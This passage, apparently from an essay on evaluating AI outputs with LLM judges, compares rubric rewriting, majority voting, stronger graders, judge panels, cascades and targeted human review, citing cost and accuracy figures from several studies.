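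An evaluator needs labels to find out which prompt helps. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried to improve rubrics without labels. They found the clauses on which five LLM judges disagreed most and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 (Krippendorff's alpha), but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On HealthBench criteria, the rewriting did not detectably change agreement among the judges and did not bring them closer to the physicians. An evaluator who measured only consistency would have counted the new summary rubric as an improvement.

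A stronger grader can correct errors that a weaker one makes on every call. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 scored 12.3 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B, far more than any grader gained from voting. But a smaller upgrade may help less than voting. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat V4 Flash by only 2.5 points, while Flash gained 3.3 points from three votes on the voting subset.

The price difference varies just as much. For Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5.6 Terra cost eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost three times as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same as taking three votes from Flash. Zhang and colleagues paid about six times as much for Gemini 3.5 Flash as for Jev and gained 5.2 percentage points of accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview cost six times as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash and gained 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

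Adding different graders has had mixed results. SynthAVE's panel did better than each of its judges. Hossain and colleagues' three-judge majority was right on 93.3% of RewardBench pairs, compared with an average of 92% for the individual judges. On a set of safety comparisons, however, the majority scored 68%, while the individual judges averaged 71%. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel significantly more accurate than its best member.

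They also tested cascades, in which Jev's most confident verdicts are final and the rest of the cases go to an LLM. On seven of nine datasets, a cascade designed to match the best LLM judge cost less than half as much as that judge. But even with the more expensive LLMs as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 1.7 points. The cascades kept Jev's confident errors, and the LLMs would usually have made the same errors.

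Small changes to the request can also make the votes more varied without another model. Zhang and colleagues combined answers to three versions of each request. The versions differed in the other statements they showed and the answers they required. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points across the four models on the first 30 contracts. On the other 93, it fell for three of the four, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero.

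### What human review can catch

Another option is to take a few votes and send the criteria with split verdicts to a person. This catches errors only when the votes disagree. On the criteria GPT-OSS-120B usually got wrong, a single call was wrong 89.5% of the time on average. If that rate applied to every criterion in the group, all three votes would be wrong about 72% of the time, and all nine would be wrong 37% of the time. Variation between criteria would make unanimous errors more common, so reviewing only three-vote splits would miss at least 72% of these errors.

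Human labeling is expensive but feasible. Peng and colleagues estimate that annotating RuVerBench took about 500 hours and would cost around $24,500 at US rates. That is about 12 minutes and $10 per criterion, including both sets of labels and the adjudication. If 50 of 1,000 criteria had split votes, reviewing them to the same standard would take about ten hours and cost about $500.

Some of that time would be better spent checking a random sample that includes unanimous verdicts, because nothing else reveals how often the grader is consistently wrong. If a grader passes 70% of responses, it may be perfectly accurate, with 70% meeting the criterion. But it would also pass 70% if only half met the criterion and it passed all of those plus 40% of the rest. Extra votes can't distinguish between these two cases.

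Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that, without gold labels, even unlimited data from LLM judges generally can't determine the true scores of the systems being tested. With binary verdicts, the judges can still rank the systems correctly if the judges' error rates are the same for every system and they pass good responses more often than bad ones. An evaluator who wants only a ranking may therefore not need labels, but has to assume that the grader doesn't favor any of the systems.

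Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure each judge's accuracy, identify shared errors and choose a voting rule. An evaluator could also use this set to test whether voting helps at all, by collecting nine verdicts on each labelled criterion and comparing the accuracy of single verdicts with that of majorities before paying for votes on the rest.

### The reply from supporters of voting

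Peng and colleagues say that voting mainly reduces sampling noise and can't fix the errors a grader makes consistently. Yagubyan warns that a preference for the first response can skew a majority, and that the choice of judge may do more damage than random variation within one judge. Supporters can defend voting as a way to reduce noise without claiming that it corrects misreadings. By that standard, nine votes that settle on the wrong verdict have worked as intended, because the majority accurately reflects what the grader usually decides.

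GPT-OSS-120B's score declined partly because voting removed verdicts that were right by luck. On criteria the grader usually got wrong, a single call was still right 10.5% of the time, which raised the single-call score. Those correct verdicts were unreliable anyway, since another run would probably have reversed them.

This defense is limited for an evaluator who only wants more correct verdicts, since a lucky correct verdict counts as much as any other. It matters more to a developer trying to improve the grader. In the RuVerBench coding test, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most from voting, but its best gain was 4.5 points, about a quarter of the 18.7 points between its single-call score on the full coding set and 100. The proportion was about a fifth for Kimi K2.6 and about 3% for Seed 2.0 Pro. Most of the remaining errors were ones the grader would make again on the next run. A developer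 can look for those errors in a labelled sample, change the prompt, and compare majority verdicts before and after, with less risk of mistaking a lucky run for an improvement.
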